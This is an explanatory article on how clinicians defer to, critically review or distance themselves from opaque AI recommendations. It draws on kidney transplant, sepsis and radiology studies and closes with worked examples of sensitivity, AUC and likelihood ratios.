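# AI recommendations that clinicians cannot explain: deference, critical review and distancing

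## What decision support does and how clinicians can respond to it

A decision support system is software that gives a clinician a prediction, diagnosis or treatment suggestion for a particular patient. Researchers at the Charité, a university hospital in Berlin, built one for kidney transplant patients. Suppose one of these patients comes in for a routine check two years after the operation. The patient feels well, and creatinine, a blood value that doctors use to follow kidney function, has hardly changed since the last visit. Yet the system shows a score in the red zone, which means a high risk that the body will reject the kidney within 90 days. A short list beside the score shows the inputs that influenced it most, including the number of laboratory values recorded in the past 60 days. The doctor cannot see why that number should raise a stable patient's risk.

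The patient is invented, but the screen follows the dashboard that Roller, Mayrdorfer and colleagues (2022) describe in *Evaluation of a clinical decision support system for detection of patients*. A recommendation is any output of such a system that bears on a decision, including a bare risk score. The rationale is the reasons why the system gave this output for this patient. The explanation is whatever the system displays as its rationale, which may not match how the software arrived at the score. On the Berlin dashboard, the explanation is a feature attribution, a list of influential inputs. Opacity means that a user cannot find out or follow how an output came about.

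### What the systems put on the screen

Hospitals use risk scores more than any other kind of decision support. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 national survey and found that 70% of hospitals used AI to predict the course or risks of inpatients. Sepsis is a typical target. The clinician usually sees a number or a coloured warning level. The Berlin dashboard also shows a graph of the patient's scores over the past year.

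Image readers, used at 55% of the hospitals, analyze X-rays, scans and similar images. They may flag a suspicious radiograph or assign a category, such as a grade on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Treatment recommenders, used at 41%, propose what to do next. One well-known example, *Watson for Oncology*, drew therapy options for cancer patients from the medical literature. Its makers intended it as an alternative to the meeting at which specialists agree on a plan.

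The systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* (2026) describes how OpenEvidence, a language-model platform popular with American clinicians, retrieves passages from a curated set of medical sources and writes an answer with citations. Asking it for the usual dose of a drug is closer to looking something up in a textbook than asking for decision support. But when a clinician enters a patient's details and asks what to do, the same software is giving decision support.

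In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 72% of US physicians reported using at least one AI application in their practice. The association's headline figure of 81% is less useful because it also counts physicians who were unsure which tools their practice offered. Much of the use is for reading and paperwork. For example, 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, while only 17% used it to assist with diagnosis.

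These are self-reports, but OpenEvidence's logs are consistent with them. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026), the platform's monthly users, who include nurse practitioners and physician assistants, rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and 51.9% of their queries concerned clinical decisions. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), a blog essay on the same study, reports that 556,200 of the 952,008 clinicians in the study were physicians and that three of the study's authors came from the company. The study has no data on whether the answers were right.

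### Why the rationale may be out of reach

The Berlin model runs about 300 inputs through 300 small decision trees. Each tree is a chain of at most three yes-or-no tests, such as whether creatinine is above a certain value. Training adds the trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. The final score is the sum of all the trees' contributions, so one patient's score can depend on as many as 900 tests. A single tree is easy to read, but nobody can hold 300 in mind, particularly because the inputs interact. The same creatinine value may raise the score in one patient and hardly matter in another whose transplant is older. The model is this hard to follow even though Roller and colleagues chose its type partly because non-experts find it easier to understand than the alternatives.

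Clinicians cannot interpret even the individual steps of a deep neural network, the technology behind language models and many image-reading systems. The network passes its input through many layers of arithmetic, and the individual numbers inside it do not stand for clinical findings. *Cognitive Tunneling in Obstetrics and Gynecology* (2026), a review of how clinicians fix on one interpretation too early, notes that many of these systems give recommendations without any interpretable account of the reasoning. Samhammer, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *Nothing works without the doctor*, observe that growing computational complexity also makes it harder for designers to know how and why an output arose.

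Sometimes doctors cannot explain a recommendation because they have not seen the data behind it. The inputs in Berlin include averages and slopes that the software calculates from successive laboratory values, as well as single words from findings and diagnoses. Few doctors read a record that way. Doctors can also read free-text notes and older results that the model cannot access, and can talk to the patient. A doctor's judgment may therefore differ from the model's score because the two are based on different information.

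The count of laboratory values is a different sort of obstacle, because the doctor can see and understand it but it gives no clinical reason. *When performance is not enough* (Roller, Burchardt and colleagues, 2023) discusses this input. In its data, many recent tests were a good sign that something was wrong, whereas a physician would say that the patient needed more tests because some values were borderline. The same group found that physicians justified their own risk estimates with trends ("raising since the last few months"), absent symptoms, and judgements such as whether the patient seemed fit or was taking the medication. A list of inputs contains little of this, and publishing the model's code would not help the doctor in the example either. *MDEF-AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for evaluating clinical AI, describes a communication gap between what a system communicates and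 what clinicians find meaningful, and argues that this gap exists independently of technical transparency.

The screen doesn't show why those extra tests were ordered. If a colleague ordered them out of worry, the high score partly reflects that worry, and the doctor should find out what prompted it. If the tests were for a travel certificate, the input is probably misleading.

### Deference, critical review and distancing

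A doctor who defers adopts the recommendation instead of making their own assessment. In the example, the doctor sees the red output and orders a kidney biopsy, or raises the dose of immunosuppressive drugs, without working out whether the rest of the record supports that decision. The inclination to defer can be strong when the system is opaque. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of the ethical literature, reports that several scholars expect users to treat a black-box system as an authority and feel compelled to follow it, because its large database gives them reason to believe that the output is correct.

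Critical review means checking the recommendation against the patient's data and one's own assessment before accepting or rejecting it. The doctor checks the past year's creatinine values instead of only the last two, looks up who ordered the recent tests, and asks the patient about missed doses. The review may end in a biopsy or a decision to wait. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) sees clinicians in general moving from making decisions to reviewing what AI produces, "often with limited insight into how or why" the system reached its conclusion. The agency doubts that people are consistently good at such review.

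Distancing means that a clinician sets the recommendation aside and goes back to their own judgement because they cannot understand its rationale. The term comes from Samhammer and colleagues, who interviewed 14 kidney transplant doctors after a trial run of the Berlin system. In the example, the doctor looks at the list, cannot make sense of the laboratory count, and ignores the score.

Distancing is hard for an observer to distinguish from a critical review that ends in rejection, because in both cases the patient goes home without a biopsy and the record contains at most an override. A doctor who rejects the score after a review can name something about the patient or the data that counts against it, whereas a doctor who distances can say only that the score made no sense. Distancing also differs from not consulting the tool at all. *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented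 AI risk prediction* (Osmanodja, Spencker and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which all but one of the doctors who answered a survey had used a later version of the Berlin tool in 30% of visits or fewer. Their reasons included lack of time and lack of clinical consequence, and a better explanation on the screen would do little about these barriers to use.

### When following is wrong, and when rejecting is

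Deference, critical review and distancing can each help or harm the patient. The outcome depends on whether the recommendation was correct, which the doctor does not know at the time.

| | The recommendation is correct | The recommendation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The doctor follows it** | The doctor catches the rejection early | Over-reliance: the patient has a needless biopsy |
| **The doctor rejects it** | Under-reliance: the doctor misses the rejection | The patient avoids a needless biopsy |

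Over-reliance is following wrong recommendations, and under-reliance is rejecting correct ones. Deference leads to the outcomes in the table's upper row and distancing to those in the lower row, while critical review can lead to either. Distancing does no harm when the recommendation was wrong and there was nothing else to find. It does harm when the recommendation was correct, and also in a case the table does not show, where the alarm was wrong but checking it would have turned up something useful. When Roller and colleagues reviewed their system's false alarms, they found that certain risk factors had been present and that some of the patients had the predicted event shortly after the 90 days ended. A doctor who had looked into such an alarm would have had reason to watch the patient more closely.

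Researchers have paid more attention to the upper right-hand cell, which they call automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough scrutiny. The idea comes from aviation and covers both errors of commission, where the operator follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, where the operator fails to act because the system gave no warning. For example, a doctor may not look at a patient who is getting worse because the patient's score is green. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026) traces this vocabulary to Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 distinguished the misuse of automation from its disuse, roughly the same distinction as over-reliance and under-reliance.

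*Augmentation or erosion* (2026) treats an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of the bias. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested BI-RADS category. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms graded correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience reduced the effect, but much of it remained. The suggestions came from the experimenters rather than a working product, and the review warns against applying the figures to practice. The experiment shows how strongly a trusted suggestion can influence trained readers, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens on a ward.

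Clinicians can also rely too little on decision support. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, found clinicians who accepted incorrect recommendations and others who dismissed alerts or distrusted the system from the start. In some studies, clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw the system make an error, even though it was still performing within the expected range. Both tendencies can occur in the same clinical setting, so a general instruction to trust the software more, or less, is a poor remedy.

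### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

A risk score is a matter of degree, so it can be right or wrong only once someone picks a threshold above which it counts as an alarm. Suppose six patients have scores of 80, 60, 45, 40, 20 and 10, and those scoring 80 and 40 later reject their transplanted kidneys. With the threshold at 50, the patients scoring 80 and 60 set off an alarm.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome who get an alarm, here one of two, or 50%. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome who get no alarm, here three of four, or 75%. Lowering the threshold to 35 triggers alarms for both rejections and raises sensitivity to 100%, but the patient who scored 45 now also gets a false alarm, and specificity drops to 50%. For a given set of scores, lowering the threshold never reduces the number of false alarms.

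The AUC does not depend on a threshold. If each patient who has the outcome is paired with each patient who does not, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the patient with the outcome has the higher score. The six patients make eight such pairs. The patient with a score of 80 has the higher score in all four of their pairs, and the patient with a score of 40 does in two, so the AUC is six out of eight, or 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

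In the trial by Osmanodja and colleagues, the tool predicted loss of the transplant within a year with an AUC of 0.923. At the red threshold, sensitivity was 84% and specificity 83%. At the lower, yellow threshold, the tool flagged every patient who lost the transplant, but specificity was only 60%, so about four in ten of the patients who kept their kidney also got a yellow or red warning. Only ten of the 76 patients lost the transplant, so all of these figures are rough. Sensitivity and specificity can also be used to calculate the likelihood ratio, the factor by which a test result multiplies the odds that a disease is present.

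A model with a high AUC can still have serious problems. AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients, so halving every score would leave it unchanged, even though a patient with a score of 80 would now have a 40. AUC also depends on which patients the model is tested on. The rejection model in Berlin had an AUC of 0.83 in the developers' internal validation and 0.75 in a separate test on 120 patients.

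A related model for infections had an AUC of 0.80 for the next 90 days and 0.77 for the next 360. The small drop surprised Roller and colleagues, because events that far ahead should be much harder to predict. They suspected that the model was identifying patients whose risk is generally high, rather than patients who were developing a problem. The rejection model's AUC also falls only slightly over longer periods, from 0.83 to 0.81. If the same explanation applies, a red score in a patient who looks well may reflect a long-standing risk, and the doctor will not find the reason for it in this month's results.

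## Recognising distancing when a recommendation makes no sense

A doctor who searches this month's results and finds no reason for a red score still has to decide what to do about it. The closest account of what doctors do then comes from Samhammer and colleagues' interviews in Berlin with doctors who had tried the Charité system on past cases.

### What the Berlin doctors said

The team invited every senior doctor at the hospital who had experience with kidney transplants and no part in designing or running the study. Seven took part, and the team then recruited seven junior doctors to match. The interviewers asked open questions about the doctors' experience of the system and about trust, transparency and responsibility. Interviews like these can show what kinds of behaviour occur and how doctors account for them, but not how common each kind is. The paper doesn't report how many doctors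 distanced themselves.

Some doctors started from the score. One said that "it immediately gives me a direction in which I think". She then went through the record, found the direction confirmed each time, and felt that the system had saved her work. She was still wary of it, and described herself and her colleagues as "professionally suspicious". A large proportion of the doctors finished their own assessment first and then used the score as a second opinion, to see whether they had missed something. One doctor, for whom the system meant extra work, did this because "otherwise one becomes so lazy in thinking".

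A doctor who starts from the score has not yet formed a view that it could contradict, and reads the record with the score in mind. This may be partly why the first doctor always found the score confirmed. Distancing is easier to see in doctors who use the score as a second opinion, because they already have a view to compare it with.

Doctors became less distrustful when the score matched their own view and uncertain when it differed. In most cases of disagreement, they questioned their own assessment, which is what a second opinion is for. But when they could not understand the difference, some quickly went back to their own view altogether. One doctor said she "went along with it a bit" when she and the system agreed, but added, "if I found it completely absurd, then I simply ignored it".

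The paper's summary table leaves out the middle of the sequence and includes only that uncertainty led doctors to fall back quickly on their own assessment. The fuller account in the text is more useful for recognising distancing, because a doctor who hesitates over a surprising score, or goes back to the laboratory values, is not distancing yet.

Samhammer and colleagues take "absurd" to mean that the doctor could not explain the system's assessment. That reading is plausible, but a doctor might also call a score absurd because she knows it relies on an alarming creatinine value from a mislabelled sample. She would then have a good reason to ignore it. It is unclear from the quotation which meaning the quoted doctor intended, and an observer on the ward who heard the same words would have to ask.

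A doctor who uses agreement as a test of the system, following the score only when it matches her own view, will feel more confident but make the same decisions she would have made without it. The score can benefit the patient only when it differs from her view, which is also when it is most likely to look wrong.

A missing rationale alone did not put these doctors off. They knew that nobody can make every step of such a system comprehensible, and did not ask for that. They wanted clinical studies showing that the system worked and was not biased against certain groups, and outputs they could reasonably explain, partly because patients would not trust bare figures. They also accepted unexplained judgements from people. One doctor said that very experienced clinicians sometimes decide on gut instinct, and that she had often seen such decisions turn out not to be wrong. She had watched those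 colleagues over many cases, whereas the doctors had only just encountered the system.

### What the Berlin doctors predicted

Interviews depend on what people remember and how they see themselves. Roller and colleagues recorded doctors' predictions with and without the same system. Four junior and four senior doctors each read the records of 15 patients unaided. After a short tutorial, they read the records of 15 other patients with the dashboard. They had up to 30 minutes per patient and estimated, from 0 to 100%, each patient's chance of rejecting the transplant within 90 days and chance of losing it. The table shows the AUCs.

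| | System alone | Doctors alone | Doctors with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rejection, all doctors** | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Junior doctors | | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Senior doctors | | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| **Loss of the transplant, all doctors** | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Junior doctors | | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Senior doctors | | 0.81 | 0.73 |

The system ranked patients better than the doctors did, yet doctors who could see its scores did no better than those who could not. In the rejection figures, junior doctors improved from not much better than chance to about the system's level, while senior doctors dropped from 0.71 to chance.

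Distancing does not explain the seniors' result very well. If the seniors had ignored the scores, they should have done about as well as they did without them. Roller and colleagues suggest something close to distancing, that juniors may be more open to new technology and seniors more confident in their own opinion, although they say that the reason remains unclear.

The seniors' estimates also moved towards the system's. Without the dashboard, the doctors' estimates were on average 6 points higher than the system's score, and with it the average difference was almost exactly zero. This shift was statistically significant for the juniors but not for the seniors. However, the average is a weak measure, because an estimate 24 points above the system's score cancels out one 24 points below it. The spread of the differences (their standard deviation) is more informative. It fell from about 32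 points to 24 among the juniors and from 31 to 24 among the seniors, which suggests that the seniors weren't disregarding the system either.

Chance could explain much of this. Each doctor read different patients in the two parts of the study, so an easier or harder set of records could look like an effect of the system. The four seniors read 60 records in each part. With 25 rejections among the 120 test patients, each part would have included about a dozen, and an AUC based on so few events can change a lot by chance. Even the juniors' large gain missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.075).

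Roller and colleagues found the same pattern in *When performance is not enough*, which tested a model for infections. Junior doctors' results rose from 0.58 to 0.64 with the system, while senior doctors' results fell from 0.68 to 0.61. This is only modest support, because the study again used four junior and four senior doctors at the same hospital and gave each doctor different patients in the two parts.

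### Correct warnings that the doctors did not follow

The individual predictions are more informative about distancing than the averages. Of the 25 patients who rejected their transplant, the unaided doctors predicted 12 and the system flagged 14, but only seven patients were on both lists. Acting on every warning from either source would have caught 19 of the 25, or 76%. The doctors and the system each caught between 59% and 67% of transplant losses, and together they caught 81%. Together they also caught 29 of 38 infections, including 11 that only the system found and two that only the doctors found.

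Acting on both sources would also cause more false alarms. Of the unaided doctors' predictions of rejection, 41% were correct, compared with 33% in the combined list.

The doctors who had the dashboard got little of this benefit. They predicted eight of the 25 rejections, fewer than the doctors without it. They predicted seven of the 14 rejections that the system had flagged, so they turned down half of its correct warnings. They were right to be doubtful in general, because the system also raised 29 false alarms for rejection, and they turned down at least 17 of those. But as far as these small numbers can show, they rejected false warnings only slightly more often than correct ones.

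The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors. Roller and colleagues counted a yellow or red score as a warning, but counted a doctor's estimate as a prediction of rejection only if it was above 50%. If a doctor saw a yellow score and raised her estimate from 10% to 40%, they counted her as having dismissed the warning, even though she had taken it into account.

Only the system predicted six of the outcomes, five of which were rejections. Doctors missed them both with and without the system's warning on the screen. When the team reviewed the records, most of these cases were not obvious at first sight. Roller and colleagues think that closer monitoring might have prevented some of the outcomes if doctors had trusted the system enough to act. That is possible, but nobody treated any patient on the basis of these predictions, so we cannot tell from this study. The team also did not record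 why the doctors did not accept the warnings. Some may have distanced themselves, while others may have checked the record carefully, found nothing, and made a reasonable judgement that turned out to be wrong.

The dashboard displayed its list of influential inputs throughout, along with a list of the inputs that most influenced the model's predictions in general. In the model for transplant loss, the two most important inputs by a wide margin were the time since the last transplantation and the number of transplants the patient had received. Any nephrologist understands both, but a doctor could not learn from either what had changed since the last visit or what to do about it.

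After the test, several of the doctors still asked for more explanation of how the system reached its assessments. They also suggested links to relevant research and a way to influence which inputs the system used. Putting scores in the record does not seem to be enough, since Osmanodja and colleagues found that the later version did not lead to more conversations with patients about treatment options.

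The Berlin studies therefore show, from doctors' own accounts, that distancing happens, and that doctors with an explanation on the screen can miss correct warnings, but they do not link the two findings. Samhammer and colleagues interviewed 14 doctors, while the reader study included only eight, and did not match doctors' interview answers to their predictions. All the evidence comes from one hospital and one experimental system.

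### Ignoring advice about sepsis

Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, often have to decide whether to give fluids through a drip, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), or both. Experts disagree about the doses and timing, so a clinician can rarely be sure that a surprising recommendation is wrong.

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while they decided on treatment for four patients from a hospital database. The clinicians treated the first patient without help and saw a model's recommendations for the other three. The model sorts patients into 750 groups and, for each group, picks the combination of fluid and vasopressor doses with the best estimated chance of survival. The researchers chose moments when the model disagreed with what most clinicians had done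 in the past, so the study shows how people handle disagreement but gives little evidence of how often it arises.

Seven clinicians ignored the advice, meaning it never affected their decisions. Twelve negotiated with it, taking up some parts of a recommendation and changing, rejecting or postponing others. Three considered it, accepting it completely in some cases and dismissing it completely in others. The remaining two relied on it for at least part of every decision.

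The seven who ignored the advice were not necessarily distancing themselves. Sivaraman and colleagues grouped clinicians by what happened to their decisions, but distancing depends on their reasons. One of the seven reasoned in some detail, turning down a vasopressor and a small dose of fluid because the patient's high blood sugar was probably making her lose a lot of water in her urine. In three of the group's 21 decisions, the clinician did not mention the advice, although it was clearly visible on the screen, so there is no way to tell why they ignored it.

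The case that looks most like distancing involves one of the negotiators. A chart listed low blood urea nitrogen, a measure doctors use to assess kidney function, among the features behind a recommendation. The clinician wondered why a low value "would lead to starting fluids and not vasopressors", could not work it out, and went against the advice. The chart could not have answered the question, because it explained why the model had put the patient into a particular group but not why one treatment should work better than another in that group.

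The clinicians rated the advice as more useful when it came with a chart like this, but they chose the same treatment as the model about 42% of the time with or without one, compared with 33% when they saw no advice.

Some recommendations looked absurd for reasons that had nothing to do with the patient. When the model proposed 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours, one clinician said it was "like sprinkling water on her". The model can recommend only five levels of fluid, and its developers set them so that each covered a similar share of the past data. Patients probably received little fluid in most four-hour periods, so the levels came out low. A clinician who knew this could have disregarded the exact amount and kept the general advice to give fluid, but one who did not know it had good reason to doubt the rest of the recommendation.

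A recommendation that seems absurd to a clinician can still be right. Eight of the clinicians expected the model to follow the standard guideline, which puts fluids before vasopressors. One was "rapidly losing faith" when it suggested vasopressors for a patient whose blood pressure did not seem low. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that some evidence favours giving vasopressors early, and that nobody can know which treatment would have been better for this patient.

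A simple record of acceptance and rejection can miss much of what the negotiators do. One clinician had no real objection to a small dose of a vasopressor, but wanted to give fluids first and add the drug if the patient did not respond within a couple of hours. A computer log might record this as an override, even though the clinician had accepted most of the plan.

Eleven clinicians said they would want more information from the bedside. One explained that if the model recommended a different amount of fluid, they would raise the patient's legs and use ultrasound to see whether more fluid was likely to help. This is critical review, and it works even if the clinician never finds out how the model reached its recommendation.

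Seniority did not predict who would ignore the advice. Five of the seven clinicians who ignored it were attending physicians, the most senior grade in the study, but so were both of the clinicians who always followed some part of it. With 24 people this is weak evidence, but it is another reason for caution about the difference between juniors and seniors in Berlin.

### Three radiology departments, three opaque systems

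Thinking aloud in front of a researcher may make people more thoughtful than usual. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed 40 radiologists during their ordinary work in three departments of a large American teaching hospital. They spent more than 500 hours there over ten months. The chest department used AI to find signs of lung cancer on CT scans, the breast department used it to read mammograms, and the paediatric department used it to estimate the maturity of children's bones from hand X-rays.

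The radiologists in all three departments formed their own opinion before opening the system's result. None of the systems gave reasons, and in most of the cases the researchers observed, the result differed from the radiologist's opinion. When this happened, the radiologists became less certain, much like the doctors in Berlin.

Only the chest radiologists regularly examined the system's results closely. When it circled a spot they had not reported, they zoomed in and scrolled through the neighbouring slices of the scan. They changed the contrast to judge the spot's size, shape and density, and checked older scans to see whether it had changed. One radiologist overruled one of three unexpected marks and added the other two to his findings. Another recognised two marks as normal parts of the bones, which can resemble nodules (small lumps that may be cancer).

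The second radiologist could check the places the system had marked without ever learning why it had marked them, because he could look at each one. A claim that a patient has a high risk of rejecting a kidney within 90 days is much harder to check, because the doctor can't look at any one place in the record and see that it is false.

The paediatric radiologists had a similar problem, as their system gave a bone age in years and months, such as 11 years and 8 months, while they were used to comparing the X-ray with a textbook that has one picture for each year. One radiologist judged a child's bone age to be between 8 and 9, then saw that the system had put it close to 10. She said she would try to find out why. She went back to the same X-ray and textbook, found nothing new, and decided that the system was overestimating. The developers could have supplied a map of the areas of the X-ray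 that had most influenced the result, but the hospital had not installed that feature.

The breast department shows that giving radiologists something to look at is not enough. Its system also marked exact locations, but the radiologists usually glanced at the marks and dismissed them, especially in areas they had already judged to be normal. In their experience, the system marked a great many harmless calcifications (tiny deposits of calcium). They were also short of time, as each of them assessed more than 100 patients on a typical day, at an average of less than three minutes per patient.

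Probing a result takes time, but Lebovitz and colleagues do not report how many minutes. A chest radiologist thought it was "worth the extra time" because the system made nodules stand out that he might otherwise miss. A breast radiologist said that evaluating the marks was not worth her time. If probing took her one extra minute per patient, it would add an hour and forty minutes to a day with 100 patients.

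Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons why the chest department behaved differently. Its radiologists thought the system detected things they did not, they were under less extreme time pressure than the breast radiologists, and a CT scan offers many more ways to examine a finding than a single X-ray. The departments differed in all these respects at once, so the study cannot show which mattered most. The systems were about equally opaque, though, so opacity alone cannot explain why only the chest radiologists engaged with the results.

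The researchers also could not tell whether the chest radiologists made better diagnoses, because they did not have the patients' long-term outcomes. In one case, a breast radiologist recalled a patient for further images because of an area that the system had not marked. A colleague then judged the area benign. If the first radiologist had given the system's result some weight, the patient might have avoided the recall. Doing the same for another patient with the same result might have left a cancer unexamined.

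The response in the breast department was also not quite distancing as Samhammer and colleagues describe it. The radiologists complained that they could not understand the marks, but they also dismissed them because so many earlier marks had been useless. A better explanation might help a doctor who cannot make sense of a result, but it will do little for one who expects the result to be wrong, who would probably benefit more from fewer false alarms.

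### Telling distancing from other ways of saying no

The number of rejected recommendations is a poor guide to distancing. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists who used a system to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the cases the system flagged at first and 12% by the second year. This drop could mean that they had learned to check the system's findings properly or that they had stopped checking.

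To recognise distancing, an observer has to look at what clinicians do after they see the recommendation and ask them about it. The signs in the table come from the Berlin, intensive care and radiology cases, and are applied to the transplant patient with the red score and stable creatinine. Researchers have not yet tested whether two observers would sort the same cases the same way.

| | Distancing | Reasoned rejection | Partial acceptance |
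|---|---|---|---|
| **The reason the doctor gives** | The score makes no sense | The extra blood tests were for a travel certificate | The risk may be real, but a biopsy is too much for now |
| **What the doctor does after seeing the score** | Moves on, or rereads the same results | Finds out who ordered the tests and why, and checks older results | Checks the record and decides which part of the advice to follow |
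| **What would change the doctor's mind** | The doctor cannot say | A rise in creatinine with no other explanation | A worse result at the next test |
| **The plan for the patient** | The same as before | Usually the same as before | An earlier blood test or appointment |

The doctor's reason for doubting the score is probably the most useful sign. A colleague can quickly ask what about this patient makes her think the score is wrong. A doctor who has distanced herself will tend to talk about the system rather than the patient. This test is not foolproof, because people are good at finding reasons for decisions they have already made. The reason is more convincing if the doctor looked for it before deciding. The record may show this, for instance if she opened the older laboratory results after the score appeared.

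The time a clinician spends on a recommendation can be a misleading sign of distancing. An experienced radiologist may recognise a harmless calcification at a glance and reject the mark for a good reason without stating it. The paediatric radiologist looked again but still had no new evidence. It is more useful to ask whether the clinician looked at anything that could have shown the recommendation to be right.

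A recommendation may have an effect even when the decision stays the same. One intensive care clinician gave fluids as planned, but said that the advice had made them think more about vasopressors. If that clinician watches the patient's blood pressure more closely for the next hour, the advice has done some good even though it did not change the treatment order.

Partial acceptance is easy to overlook for the same reason. Kidney transplant patients at the Charité have check-ups three or four times a year. Suppose the doctor in the example decides against a biopsy but asks the patient to come back in two weeks instead of three months. If the hospital counts only biopsies and medication changes, it will record the warning as rejected. Someone would have to check the date of the next appointment to see that the doctor acted on it.

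## Deciding how much weight an unexplained recommendation deserves

A doctor who brings a patient back in two weeks because of an AI system's red score has given the score some weight. She could have given it more by ordering a biopsy, or none by keeping to the usual three months. She does not understand the system's rationale, so she cannot use it to decide how much weight the score deserves. She may be able to find out how often the system has been right, but ethicists disagree about whether that record is a good enough reason to rely on it.

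### Whether a track record can stand in for reasons

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) argues that a doctor has good grounds, at least for believing a result, if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time, whether or not she can follow that process. The paper calls this view computational reliabilism. The evidence of reliability comes from outside the algorithm. Developers compare its outputs with known answers and real data, and test whether a result depends on some quirk of the model. Hospitals build up a history of its successes and failures, and experts judge the results.

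Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations could serve this purpose instead. Suppose a hospital adds a second program that shows which features of a mole led a skin cancer classifier to its answer. The doctor now has to believe that the second program describes the first one correctly, and she cannot follow that program either. This argument is weaker than it seems, because the second program can have a track record too. Engineers can hide the features it lists and see whether the classifier's answer changes. Durán and Jongsma also waver on whether transparency is necessary. In their abstract they write that reliabilism does not require it, but later they call it necessary, although not sufficient.

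A broader defence of opaque tools is that doctors often don't know why their treatments work either. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. Doctors have also trusted plausible mechanisms that turned out to be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning, until trials showed otherwise. On this view, a hospital that picks a less accurate model because its doctors can understand it will miss more diagnoses and may learn nothing about causes, since the associations in a simple model need not be causal either. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) adds that intensive care doctors often rely on intuition when they decide whom to admit, so requiring AI to be explainable may hold it to a higher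 standard than doctors.

Critics of this view worry mostly about disagreement. *The Deception of Certainty* (2022) discusses a 2020 paper by Grote and Berens, who compared a doctor and an algorithm to two competent peers who reach different conclusions, and asked "how much weight should the clinician assign to the algorithm's diagnosis?" Two doctors can compare their reasons, and one may find that the other overlooked a drug or misread a scan. An algorithm cannot justify its reasoning in this way, according to arguments collected in the systematic review *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* (2025), so the doctor cannot tell which of them made the mistake.

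*When the Algorithm Speaks First* (2026) accepts that a radiologist may recognise a lesion at a glance and be unable to say how, but maintains that colleagues still differ from models, partly because we can question them and hold them to account. A doctor can ring the radiologist and ask whether the shadow could be an old scar. Even if the radiologist cannot say how she recognised the lesion, she can look again with that possibility in mind.

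The critics are right that doctors need reasons, but those reasons don't have to describe the inner workings of what they use. A psychiatrist cannot fully explain why lithium works, but she knows which patients it has helped in trials, what blood level is safe and what the signs of poisoning are. A colleague who objects to the prescription can argue about the patient's kidneys without mentioning the drug's mechanism.

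The same goes for MRI scanners, which Durán and Jongsma offer as an example of equipment that doctors use responsibly without fully understanding it. A doctor who cannot explain the physics still knows that a metal implant or a restless patient can spoil the image, but she cannot tell from an accuracy figure alone when an AI system is likely to fail. Lithium is also the same substance in every hospital, whereas a model's accuracy can vary between hospitals. Durán and Jongsma themselves note that Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable at a cancer centre in New York and a hospital in Copenhagen. The comparison with drugs and scanners therefore supports relying on opaque systems only where someone has tested them on similar patients and the users know how they commonly fail.

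Clinicians who believe a result must still decide what to do about it. Durán and Jongsma describe a system that predicts a dangerous infection in premature babies. One doctor gives antibiotics at once for safety, while another, also for safety, waits for the first symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both may believe the prediction. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discuss this gap between justified belief and justified action in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. They find some of the argument for reliability compelling but still see reasons for fear.

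Supporters of compulsory explanations argue that clinicians cannot justify going against a system that gives no reasons to refute. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) reports the reply that a recommendation is only one part of a full assessment, so clinicians can still exercise reasonable judgement. This seems right, but it leaves Grote and Berens's question open. A doctor needs numbers to decide whether a system's output should outweigh her own findings, because knowing that it is right "most of the time" is not enough.

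### How far one result should move an estimate

Suppose a woman has a burning sensation when she urinates, and her doctor puts the chance of a bacterial infection at 50%. She then takes a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%. Of 100 women like her, 50 have an infection, and 40 of them test positive. The other 50 have no infection, but 20 of them also test positive. So 40 of the 60 women who test positive have an infection, and a positive result raises the chance of infection from 50% to 67%. The remaining 40 women test negative, and 10 of them have an infection, so a negative result lowers the chance to 25%.

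Multiplying the odds of disease by the likelihood ratio gives the same answers and works for any starting estimate. To find the ratio:

- For a positive result, divide the sensitivity by the share of healthy patients who test positive: 80% / 40% = 2.
- For a negative result, divide the share of infected patients who test negative by the specificity: 20% / 60% = 1/3.

A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1. A positive result changes the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%, and a negative result changes them to 1 to 3, or 25%.

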